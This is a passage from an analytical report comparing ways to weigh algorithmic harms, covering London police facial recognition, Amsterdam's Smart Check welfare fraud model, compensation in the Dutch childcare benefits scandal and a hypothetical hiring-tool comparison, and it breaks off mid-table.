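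The software may not be to blame even if the imbalance is real. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but it makes little difference to the person the police stop. (People also disagree about which kinds of error ought to be equal, as the dispute over Amsterdam's welfare fraud model shows.)

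### London since the ruling

The Met has taken the technology much further than South Wales Police had in 2018.

| | South Wales, 2017–2018 | London |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | About 500,000 over 50 deployments | More than 3 million in 2025 |
| Watchlist | 919 people on the Cardiff shopping street | About 10,000 to 17,000 in 2023 and 2024 |
| Cameras | Mostly temporary, at events | Vans, and static cameras in Croydon since October 2025 |
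| Wrongful treatment | No wrongful arrest on the two days in the case | Officers detained and questioned Shaun Thompson |

Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* puts the number of faces scanned in 2025 higher, at 4.2 million. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them connected with violence against women and girls. That is about one arrest for every 3,000 scans. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the Croydon trial produced 470,000 scans, one false alert and 173 arrests. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, it is unclear how much of that fall was due to them.

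Results vary widely. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police still plans to put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

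Thompson, a Black community worker, was near London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still made him prove who he was, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) records that he was left distressed, angry and afraid that it would happen again. His case shows that the average risk of 1 in 250,000 is misleading, because a man who looks like someone on the list faces a much higher risk every time he passes a camera.

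The Met paid Thompson a settlement. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the force's new policy and lost in April 2026. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, held that the policy has clear enough rules on why and where the police may use the cameras and whom they may look for. Thompson is seeking to appeal.

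The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not have to decide whether three million scans a year strike a fair balance. They repeated the view from the Cardiff case that striking this balance is a matter of judgement, not multiplication. Yet under the policy they upheld, officers must treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects, and the judges considered this an important safeguard. A court that followed the remark about multiplication would not take the number of people into account.

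Page (2026) observes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions open. Parliament may address some of them before the courts do. In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) for a specific law, a code of practice, independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The law would limit the cameras to places where officers believe wanted people "could be present". That may not restrict their use much, because someone on a watchlist of 15,000 names could be present in almost any busy street.

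### How reliable is unscored judgement?

People who judge without a formula often disagree. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe in *Noise* how 208 US federal judges considered the same sixteen hypothetical cases and unanimously favoured prison in only three. For *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and academic experts how many civilian deaths would be proportionate to a military goal, and the answers varied widely. Two officers authorising facial recognition in different boroughs could likewise reach opposite decisions on the same facts, and each could write a sensible explanation.

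Formulas are consistent, and they often predict better than experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared the two in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, while experts did clearly better in 6% to 16%. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) found that even formulas with equal or random weights could beat experts, because they apply the same weights every time.

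This evidence supports using formulas to predict how many suspects a camera will find or how many false alerts it will give. It gives much weaker support for using them to decide whether the arrests justify the scans. Grove and colleagues could check each prediction against what happened to the patient, but there is no later outcome against which to check a judgment that half a million scans were proportionate. A formula would make officers more consistent, but if its weights were wrong, they would all make the same mistake.

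The Met has a common unit for measuring the crimes it hopes to prevent, but not for the privacy it takes away. To find crime hotspots, it divides London into hexagons and rates each one partly by the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which measures a crime by the length of prison sentence that guidelines recommend. The index counts a murder as 5,475 days and a rape as 1,825, so it scores three rapes the same as one murder.

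Defenders of judgement reply that other people can review reasons but not a bare score. The Cardiff case is good evidence for this. The Court of Appeal identified the exact phrase that made the watchlist rules too loose, a category for "persons where intelligence is required". Because the lower court gave reasons, readers can also ask whether the balance would come out the same way in London today. That court relied on the cameras being used for a limited time in a small area, with no wrongful arrests and no complaints from anyone but Bridges. Croydon's static cameras and Thompson's treatment put much of that in doubt. If the court had given the cameras 6 out of 10 for intrusion, nobody could tell which new facts should change the score.

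But reasons can accompany scores, as they do on Canada's impact assessment form, and can be missing from judgements. Judicial review is also slow. Bridges waited more than two and a half years for his final ruling, and Thompson waited more than two. And a finding of "a fair balance" doesn't establish how many more scans would have made the balance unfair.

An authorising officer could state in advance how many scans she would accept for each expected arrest, without putting a price on privacy. She might accept 3,000 for a rape suspect but only 100 for a shoplifter. A reviewer could compare her limits with those of other officers and with the results of the deployment.

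## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: unequal errors between groups

Amsterdam checked for bias when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, whereas South Wales Police used facial recognition without properly checking it. The city compared the model's errors across nationality, sex and age, corrected one imbalance, tried the model on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it.

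This case is unusually well documented. The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals.

### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each new welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Payments may be late during the investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases.

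Smart Check was meant to take over the first reading. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find errors in a higher share of them. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. People who receive too much benefit have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the main aim.

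The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out nationality, sex and age. It gave each application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56. An employee then decided whether a flagged application needed investigating, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register.

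The training data had two weaknesses. The model learned to predict which applications staff had labelled "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If staff had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could learn the same bias. Also, more than half of the training cases had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

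### Four measures of the same errors

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the city's first model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
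| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged foreigners on the first three measures but Dutch citizens on the fourth. Flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often than flags on foreign applicants.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants who are wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. That reason is sensible, but the measure understates the gap for applicants who needed no investigation. Foreigners in that group were 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged, whereas they were 29% more likely among all applicants.

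The two gaps differ because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of applications that deserve investigation. The published figures imply a base rate of about 60% for foreigners and 47% for Dutch citizens, so a smaller share of the foreigners could be wrongly flagged. These base rates come from the staff's labels, so if staff mislabelled some innocent foreigners, the real gap was probably larger.

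### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ, a model that detects the same share of errors in two groups can't also treat them equally on every other measure. In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. In A, 200 applications contain serious errors, and the model flags 160 of these along with 80 correct applications. In B, 100 applications contain serious errors, and the model flags 80 of them, so it detects 80% of the errors in both groups. To flag the same share of correct applications in B as in A (10%), the model would have to flag 90 of them. For the same share of flagged applications to be correct ones (one third), it would have to flag only 40.

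| Measure made equal | Wrongly flagged in B | False positive rate in B (10% in A) | False discovery rate in B (33% in A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 160 | 17.8% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 90 | 10% | 53% |
| False positive share | 80 | 8.9% | 50% |
| False discovery rate | 40 | 4.4% | 33% |

Each row is fair by one measure and unfair by the other three. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) set out the underlying relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. If *p* is a group's base rate, then:

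false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × detection rate

If two groups have different base rates but the same detection rate and the same false discovery rate (FDR), their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

Whoever picks the measure therefore also decides how much harm to one group is a fair match for harm to the other, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one answer. An official who equalises the false discovery rate accepts 40 wrongful flags in B as a fair match for 80 in A. The figure for B rises to 90 if the official equalises the false positive rate instead, and to 160 if the official equalises the selection rate.

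The measures also don't reflect the total number of people wrongly flagged. A model that wrongly flags 300 people in each group has equal false positive shares, while one that wrongly flags 10 people in group A and 20 in group B has unequal shares, even though it harms far fewer people in both groups.

When Amsterdam narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and foreign applicants, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, and Chouldechova's result only rules out making all of them zero.

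The law doesn't settle which measure to use. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, stresses that no such measure can replace the legal test for discrimination. A court also asks whether a difference has an objective justification, which requires a legitimate aim and a suitable, necessary means. For example, a model that selects women for breast cancer screening far more often than men is obviously justified in doing so. Weerts also interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. All of them looked at selection rates and, where they could, at wrongful flags, so they would routinely face the conflict shown in the table.

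### Reweighting and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This effectively brought the two groups' base rates closer together in the training data. The city did not try to correct the imbalance between men and women.

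| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch citizens wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| First model | Foreigners about 30% more often | Men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Not corrected |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch citizens more often | Women 22% more often |

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 and had consequences for applicants. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which is plausible because more than half of the files used to train the model deserved investigation. The city could easily have raised the cut-off, but it is harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

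Chance may partly explain the gap. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean about 92 men and 112 women were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. With numbers like these, the bias analysis probably could not have been conclusive, and openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes it as inconclusive.

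Accounts of the model's accuracy also conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. It adds that the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had fully replaced their first reading during the pilot.

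Lighthouse Reports found that the first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not checked for this difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

### Being treated as a suspect

The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates. After several meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered some variables, including year of birth, discriminatory and objected to the use of everyone's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

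The data scientists removed age and some other variables, which dealt with the council's objection to the model's design. But the council's main complaint was that the city would profile every applicant as a possible fraudster. At a fraud rate of 3%, about 1,535 of the 1,582 people in the pilot were honest, though more than 3% of applications could deserve a second look because the model also looked for innocent mistakes. Being profiled this way is a dignitary harm, and it would remain if the model's errors were equal between groups, or even if it made none.

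The city and the council both appealed to proportionality but meant different things by it. In the register, the city listed proportionality as an advantage because a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations. The council called the model disproportionate because it would score everybody to find a few. Only the city's claim depends in part on the false positive share.

Caseworkers already read every application with possible fraud in mind, so some of the suspicion predated the software. Council member Anke van der Vliet agreed that the existing process also discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. The model would have added a score, based on how earlier applicants had behaved, that an honest person could do little to dispute.

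Applicants could opt out of the scoring, and Çapkurt notes that nobody did. But applicants who need money for rent have a strong reason not to look as if they are hiding something, so their not opting out is poor evidence that they didn't mind being scored, or that their willingness to pay to avoid it was close to zero.

The city compared wrongful flags by nationality, sex and age, using the caseworkers' errors as a baseline. It also had forecasts of money saved and debts avoided. It chose the false positive share as its measure because of the harm investigations cause, but it did not measure late payments or the fear of a home visit. It counted each wrongful flag the same, whether an employee dismissed it after a few minutes with a checklist or investigators visited the applicant's home.

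Part of the council's objection could have been measured. Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government, had separately offered to report each year on whether welfare recipients felt treated with respect. A similar survey of applicants screened with and without Smart Check would have given results to report alongside the bias figures, at least for people who noticed the scoring.

### Why the city stopped

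Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. In January 2024, he wrote to the city council that bias could not be ruled out "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule it out with certainty, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable.

As a threshold rule, the alderman's standard sets the limit at zero and requires proof that the model meets it. Even a pilot a hundred times larger than the city's 1,582 applications could not provide that proof. The standard applied only to the model. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has several times postponed a promised report on bias among caseworkers.

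Groot Wassink was more candid about the politics in a later meeting, saying he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a model with enormous bias. The bias figures mattered because they made the model hard to defend in a country with a recent scandal over benefits and algorithms, but they did not show that it was worse than the caseworkers. I think stopping was still reasonable without certainty about bias, because the model's benefits were doubtful and the council representing the people affected had asked for the project to stop.

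The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. City council member Elisabeth IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The scandal concerned the childcare benefit that the Dutch tax office pays to parents. Over about six years, the office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It ordered many to repay everything they had received, which pushed some families into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

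DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that an algorithm was partly to blame. Çapkurt describes a model that scored benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud and could use nationality to do so. It disproportionately flagged single people on low incomes, people without Dutch nationality, and families with several children in childcare. Officials who received a high-risk file didn't know why the model had flagged it, and some told investigators they may have searched extra hard for evidence to confirm the score.

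Strict rules and harsh debt collection caused much of the harm. The office classed some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from a payment plan. The consultancy PwC later tried to trace the effects of the scores and often could not, so nobody knows how much of the harm the model caused.

### What the state paid for distress

In December 2020, the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. Parents whose calculated compensation is higher receive the higher amount, and they can claim further damage if they can show it. For parents whom the office treated with bias, the basic calculation, leaving out interest and legal costs, has three parts:

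- the benefit that the office wrongly withheld or reclaimed
- 25% of that amount for other financial damage
- €500 for each half-year of non-material damage, such as distress

The last item, €500 for each half-year of being treated as a fraudster, works out at about €2.74 a day. Dutch courts award the same amount per half-year when legal proceedings take unreasonably long. The standard rate includes no separate amount for lost standing, and a parent whom officials picked out because of her nationality gets the same rate as anyone else.

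The €30,000 minimum implies very different prices, as two invented families show.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit wrongly reclaimed | €1,000 | €60,000 |
| Length of the ordeal | 2 years | 5 years |
| Calculated compensation | €3,250 | €80,000 |
| Payment | €30,000 | €80,000 |
| Payment beyond the reclaimed benefit | €29,000 | €20,000 |
| The same, per year | €14,500 | €4,000 |

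If the money beyond the reclaimed benefit compensates a family for everything else it went through, the second family gets less for a longer and probably much worse experience. The government wanted to pay people quickly without making them prove their losses, after the tax office had spent years demanding proof of everything. Nobody intended the amounts to reflect how much each family had suffered.

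A separate scheme pays the victims' children according to age, from €2,000 for those under six to €10,000 for adults. Age may roughly indicate how much of the hardship a child lived through, but a ten-year-old whose family lost its home gets the same €4,000 as one whose parents hid the problem from her.

### Using the sums beforehand

To see whether an assessor could use these amounts before deploying a model, suppose a new version of Smart Check would save the projected €2.4 million a year but put 1,000 more innocent people through a month-long investigation.

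| Price used | Per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| €500 per half-year, in proportion to time | €83 | €83,000 |
| €500 for any part of a half-year | €500 | €500,000 |
| Flat minimum | €30,000 | €30 million |

The savings are larger than the harm at the first two prices and far smaller at the third. They break even at €2,400 per person, and the scheme's own amounts include some above and some below that value.

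None of the three prices fits the case. A month under investigation is much less serious than years of wrongful debt, so €30,000 is too much. Under the proportional rate, harm depends only on how long the suspicion lasts, so a false accusation that the city withdrew the next day would count as less than €3 of harm, which is too little.

The schedule gives a reasonable forecast of what a failure could cost the city. Amsterdam has about 35,000 welfare recipients. If a model had a 1% chance each year of forcing the city to pay €30,000 each to a tenth of them, the expected cost would be about €1 million a year, or more than 40% of the projected savings. An assessor could budget for that as a financial risk, but would still have to assess the harm to the recipients separately.

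## One hiring tool, five methods, different decisions

An invented example can show how much the decision depends on the method alone, because the facts stay the same while the method changes. Amsterdam, Cardiff and California differ in both, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the method.

An employer gets 100,000 job applications a year and must choose between two automated hiring tools. Design A scores applicants' video answers automatically. Design B ranks their CVs, and a person reviews the ranking. Suppose the employer knows exactly how much harm each design would do in a year:

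| Harm | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who feel demeaned | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected, losing €5,000 each | 200 | 600 |
| Error gap between ethnic groups | 4 points | 1 point |

The error gap is the difference between two ethnic groups in the percentage of suitable applicants the tool wrongly rejects. The number of people who feel demeaned is only a rough measure of dignitary harm.

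### The five results

The choice depends on the method and, for most methods, on one setting within it.

| Method | Setting | Design A | Design B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €20 per affront | €1.4 million | €3.04 million | A |
| Money | €320 per affront | €7.4 million | €3.64 million | B |
| Weighted sum | Three criteria, equal weights | 67 | 33 | B |
| Weighted sum | Dignity and group gap merged, equal weights | 50 | 50 | Tie |
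| Weighted sum | 60% on economic loss, 20% on each of the others | 40 | 60 | A |
| Risk matrix | Worst cell | 8 | 4 | B |
| Threshold | Error gap of at most 2 points | Barred | Allowed | B |
| Threshold | At most 50 casualties | Allowed | Allowed | Either |
| Judgement | Slight affronts don't add up | 200 rejections | 600 rejections | A |
| Judgement | Slight affronts add up | 18,000 more affronts | 400 more rejections | B, if 45 affronts are worse than one rejection |

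The money rows leave out the group gap. The lower price represents willingness to pay, and the higher one represents willingness to accept. Both prices are invented, but the higher is 16 times the lower, the ratio Winegar and Sunstein found for data privacy. The choice changes at about €111 per affront (€2 million ÷ 18,000). At €20 per affront, the group gap would change the choice only if each point of the gap were worth more than about €547,000.

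In the weighted sum, the worse design scores 100 on each criterion and the better one scores 0. With three equal weights, dignity and economic loss cancel out, so the design with the smaller group gap wins. These weights equate 18,000 affronts with €2 million, or €111 per affront again. With 60% of the weight on economic loss, an affront is worth only €37.

Changing the scoring scale can also change the decision. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which rescaling a criterion changes the best option under a weighted average. The employer could score the better design on each criterion in proportion to its harm instead of giving it 0. Design A would then get 33 for economic loss, and B would get 10 for dignity and 25 for the group gap. With 52% of the weight on economic loss and 24% on each of the others, A has the lower total harm on the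 original scale (48 to B's 52), but B has the lower total on the proportional one (60 to A's 65). This reversal happens only if the employer keeps the old weights after changing the scale, which is the same mistake as in the home care example.

The matrix gives an affront a severity of 2 and a wrongful rejection a severity of 4. A likelihood below 1% scores 1, one from 1% to 5% scores 2, and one from 10% to 50% scores 4. Likelihood times severity gives affronts a score of 4 × 2 = 8 under A and 2 × 2 = 4 under B, and wrongful rejections a score of 1 × 4 = 4 under both. The employer compares the designs by their highest scores, so B does better, with 4 against A's 8. A workbook described in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also uses the maximum, so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. B's 400 extra wrongful rejections don't change the result, because A's rate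 of 0.2% and B's rate of 0.6% fall in the same band. If the lowest band ended at 0.5%, B's wrongful rejections would score 8 and the designs would tie.

The cap on the error gap can rule out the design that makes far fewer mistakes about both groups. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants are suitable, half from each ethnic group. Design A could wrongly reject 80 from one group and 120 from the other (8% and 12%), while design B could wrongly reject 295 and 305 (29.5% and 30.5%). The cap would bar A. An employer might still defend the cap, since a lasting disadvantage to one group is a wrong in itself, but choosing equality here would mean wrongly rejecting 400 more suitable applicants, including more from each group. A cap of 500 total wrongful rejections would bar B instead.

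A decision by judgement depends on whether slight affronts add up. If they don't, and the group gap doesn't decide the matter, A is the better choice because it wrongly rejects fewer people. If they do, the employer has to weigh 45 affronts against one wrongful rejection. The €111 price reflects the same trade-off, since €5,000 ÷ 45 is about €111.

An invented example proves only that the methods can lead to different decisions, and an example in which they don't is just as easy to invent. If B wrongly rejected only 200 people, it would be at least as good as A on every harm, and none of the five methods would favour A.

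### Published comparisons

Researchers have applied several methods to the same real cases, though mostly outside AI. In one of the most thorough comparisons, *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery*, Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012) used 31 tools, most of them risk matrices, to rate 20 dangerous situations around industrial machines. Two teams made the ratings separately and then resolved the few discrepancies, so the remaining differences between ratings come mainly from the tools.

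Sixteen of the 20 situations got the lowest possible rating from at least one tool and the highest from another. One situation, which did not threaten anyone's life, got the lowest rating from 11 tools and the highest from four. Some of this disagreement comes from coarse scales, since a tool with only two risk levels has to rate everything as lowest or highest. But some tools also compared harms very differently. One had two severity levels, based on whether an injury is reversible, so it treated losing a fingertip as being as severe as death. The tools agreed most on the most obviously dangerous situation, which 25 of them gave their highest rating.

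Security teams face a similar problem when they decide which software flaws to fix first. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. The top 100s of four unrelated rankings would share about half a flaw on average, so the systems agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

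The systems produce different results partly because they measure different things. One rates how severe a flaw is, and another predicts whether attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. Even two versions of the same severity standard gave different scores when Hellsten and colleagues compared them on 113 flaws. The average difference was 1.5 points on a 10-point scale, and the largest was 5.7.

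Researchers can check such predictions against later attacks. Koscinski and colleagues found that, of the flaws a US agency listed as exploited, fewer than 20% had a predicted chance of exploitation above 50% at any time before they were listed. The employer has no similar way to check the price it puts on an affront.

### Sixteen transport projects in Amsterdam

The comparison closest to the hiring example concerns public spending. In *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis*, Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2021) used two methods to rank 16 projects that Amsterdam's transport authority was considering. The cost–benefit analysis used standard prices based on willingness to pay. For the participatory value evaluation, 2,498 citizens saw the projects' effects and chose which to fund with €100 million of public money. The researchers then estimated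 from these choices how likely each project was to improve social welfare.

Only two of the 16 projects had the same place in both rankings. A motorway flyover came first in the cost–benefit analysis and 13th in the citizens' ranking. The rank correlation is about 0.22, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A budget of €100 million would fund eight projects under the cost–benefit analysis and four under the citizens' ranking, with only two projects funded under both.

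The two methods gave similar weights to deaths relative to serious injuries, with one death counting as much as 8.3 serious injuries in the citizens' choices and 8.7 in the cost–benefit analysis. Their values for travel time were very different. In the cost–benefit analysis, saving a million minutes of travel each working day was worth €36 million a year, or about 14 times the value of preventing one death. In the citizens' choices, the same saving was worth less than a third as much as preventing one death, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

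This suggests that methods may give similar results for harms of a similar kind and different results for unlike ones, though one study can't establish that. The citizens' ranking was also uncertain. The projects' estimated probabilities of improving welfare ranged only from 31% to 56%, so neighbouring projects could easily swap ranks. Mouter and colleagues call their evidence indicative and don't argue that either method is better.

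In an earlier transport study, *Comparing the output of cost benefit and multi-criteria analysis* (2006), the analytic hierarchy process contradicted the cost–benefit analysis but matched the authority's final decision. The match is weak evidence that it gave the better answer, because the weights may have reflected the same priorities that guided the authority.

### When methods agree

Other comparisons found much more agreement. Nguyen, Pham and Vu (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods*, used four methods to rank 30 Vietnamese banks by six measures of financial health. Two of the methods almost reproduced an existing official-style rating. The better match had a correlation of 0.9996, the value that would result from swapping one pair of neighbouring banks in the ranking.

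Different methods often produce the same top and bottom ranks but order the middle differently. Cabral and Schachner (2025), in *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach*, ranked nine cryptocurrencies using six combinations of scaling and scoring methods. The same two were always at the top, though they sometimes swapped places, and the bottom two never moved. Dogecoin ranged from fourth to seventh. In *Informed decision-making in prioritising product variants*, all three methods gave the same top three out of ten software configurations but differed on the next three.

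This pattern makes sense because weights matter most for options with both strengths and weaknesses. An employer choosing among ten hiring tools could probably discard the worst few with little thought about the method. Choosing between designs A and B is harder because each is clearly better than the other on something that matters.

The published studies don't reliably show how often the choice of method changes a decision. Cabral and Schachner cite research in which the choice of scaling method altered 20% to 40% of rankings, but a swap between seventh and eighth place may not affect anyone. Researchers may also choose cases where they expect disagreement. None of these comparisons involved following an actual AI system to see whether a different method would have prevented its deployment.

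### Who picks the method

The employer would normally choose the method, and it has an interest in the result. Design B needs paid reviewers, so a manager who wanted to spend less on staff could adopt the €20 price or put 60% of the weight on economic loss. Choosing a method for that reason would be risk hacking, but a manager could also make the same choices in good faith.

Some methods leave more room for this than others. *Comparing cost-benefit analysis and multi-criteria analysis* traces the main differences between the two methods to welfare economics, which gives cost–benefit analysts strict procedures, while multi-criteria analysts have more freedom. Cost–benefit analysis also relies on how the people affected experience a project's effects, whereas multi-criteria analysis relies on the judgements of experts or others. In the hiring example, a cost–benefit analyst might ask applicants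 what avoiding an affront is worth to them, and a multi-criteria analyst might ask a panel of managers to give the affront a weight.

Analysts still have discretion under strict procedures, since they can use either willingness to pay or willingness to accept and still be doing standard economics. Strict procedures also don't settle how to treat people who are already badly off. *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares benefit–cost analysis with utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse-off. More concern for the worse-off could support stricter or looser pandemic controls, depending on whether the disease or the controls harm poor people more.

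In practice, the choice of method may get little attention. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) reports on interviews in which privacy professionals discussed assessing fundamental rights. Two named the method they had used, and three others did not specify one. Another worried that assessing these rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". The sample is too small to show how common these responses are, but they suggest that the method may depend on which department does the work.

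Some companies write their own formula. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer that scores hazards from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The developer also describes risk as likelihood × severity × observability, so it seems to measure severity by how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it begins. If so, a sudden, permanent injury has the same severity whether it is a lost fingertip or a death. The evaluation criticises the developer for not making clear how it scores each part.

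### Reporting several methods

One remedy is to apply several methods, vary their settings and publish all the results. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, takes a similar view of environmental risks. Its *Structuring or steering with MCA and CBA* concludes that neither cost–benefit nor multi-criteria analysis is a "cure all", and that both are most useful for the varied information they produce.

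The Dutch government has used part of this remedy to compare national threats. Pruyt and Wijnmalen (2010) describe a multi-criteria assessment that uses several sets of weights and tests how robust the results are. Someone still has to choose the sets. *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts*, by Willis, Potoglou and colleagues, examines whether the government's weight profiles were valid.

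Testing the settings of a single method is fairly common in some fields. *A Rapid Literature Review of Multi-Criteria Decision Support Methods* found that 37 of 54 studies on ranking threats to human, animal and environmental health analysed uncertainty, most often by varying the weights. According to *A review and classification of approaches for dealing with uncertainty*, a simple deterministic analysis, such as changing an input and recalculating the result, is likely to be enough for most healthcare policy decisions.

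For AI systems, *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes a "multiverse analysis", which calculates fairness scores for every combination of reasonable choices about how to build and evaluate a model. The paper tests this on a model that predicts who has public health insurance, and finds that the choice of evaluation method alone can give the same model very different fairness scores. Publishing all the scores would prevent a developer from showing only the most flattering one.

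Reporting only some combinations of methods can still mislead. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranked 135 countries under 47 combinations. Geometric averages, which limit how far a good score can make up for a bad one, changed the ranks most. But the published ranges cover only the combinations that use arithmetic averages and linear scaling, and they leave out each country's best and worst results. Adeleke and colleagues explain that these ranges are easier to interpret and fit the index's own assumptions. Even with these exclusions, South Africa, ranked 77th, has a range from 48th to 79th. Readers can't tell from the ranges how much further it would move if good scores could make up less for bad ones.

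The employer could mislead in the same way by varying the price of an affront only from €20 to €100 and truthfully reporting that A won every time.

Adding methods helps less if they share inputs. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) applies four methods to one design choice and argues that using more than one method makes the ranking more reliable. But all four use the same criteria weights, so their agreement can't show that the weights are right. Counting how many methods favour each hiring design would also be unreliable, because the employer could change the count by adding another method.

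Another format reports how often each option wins as the assumptions vary. In *Using Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Research Priority Setting*, one medical research option beat another 96% of the time and a third only 61% of the time, when the weights favoured commercial potential. This gives a better sense of how close a contest is than a single ranking does. However, the percentages depend on how the analyst spreads the assumptions:

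| What varies in the hiring example | How it varies | How often B wins |
|---|---|---|
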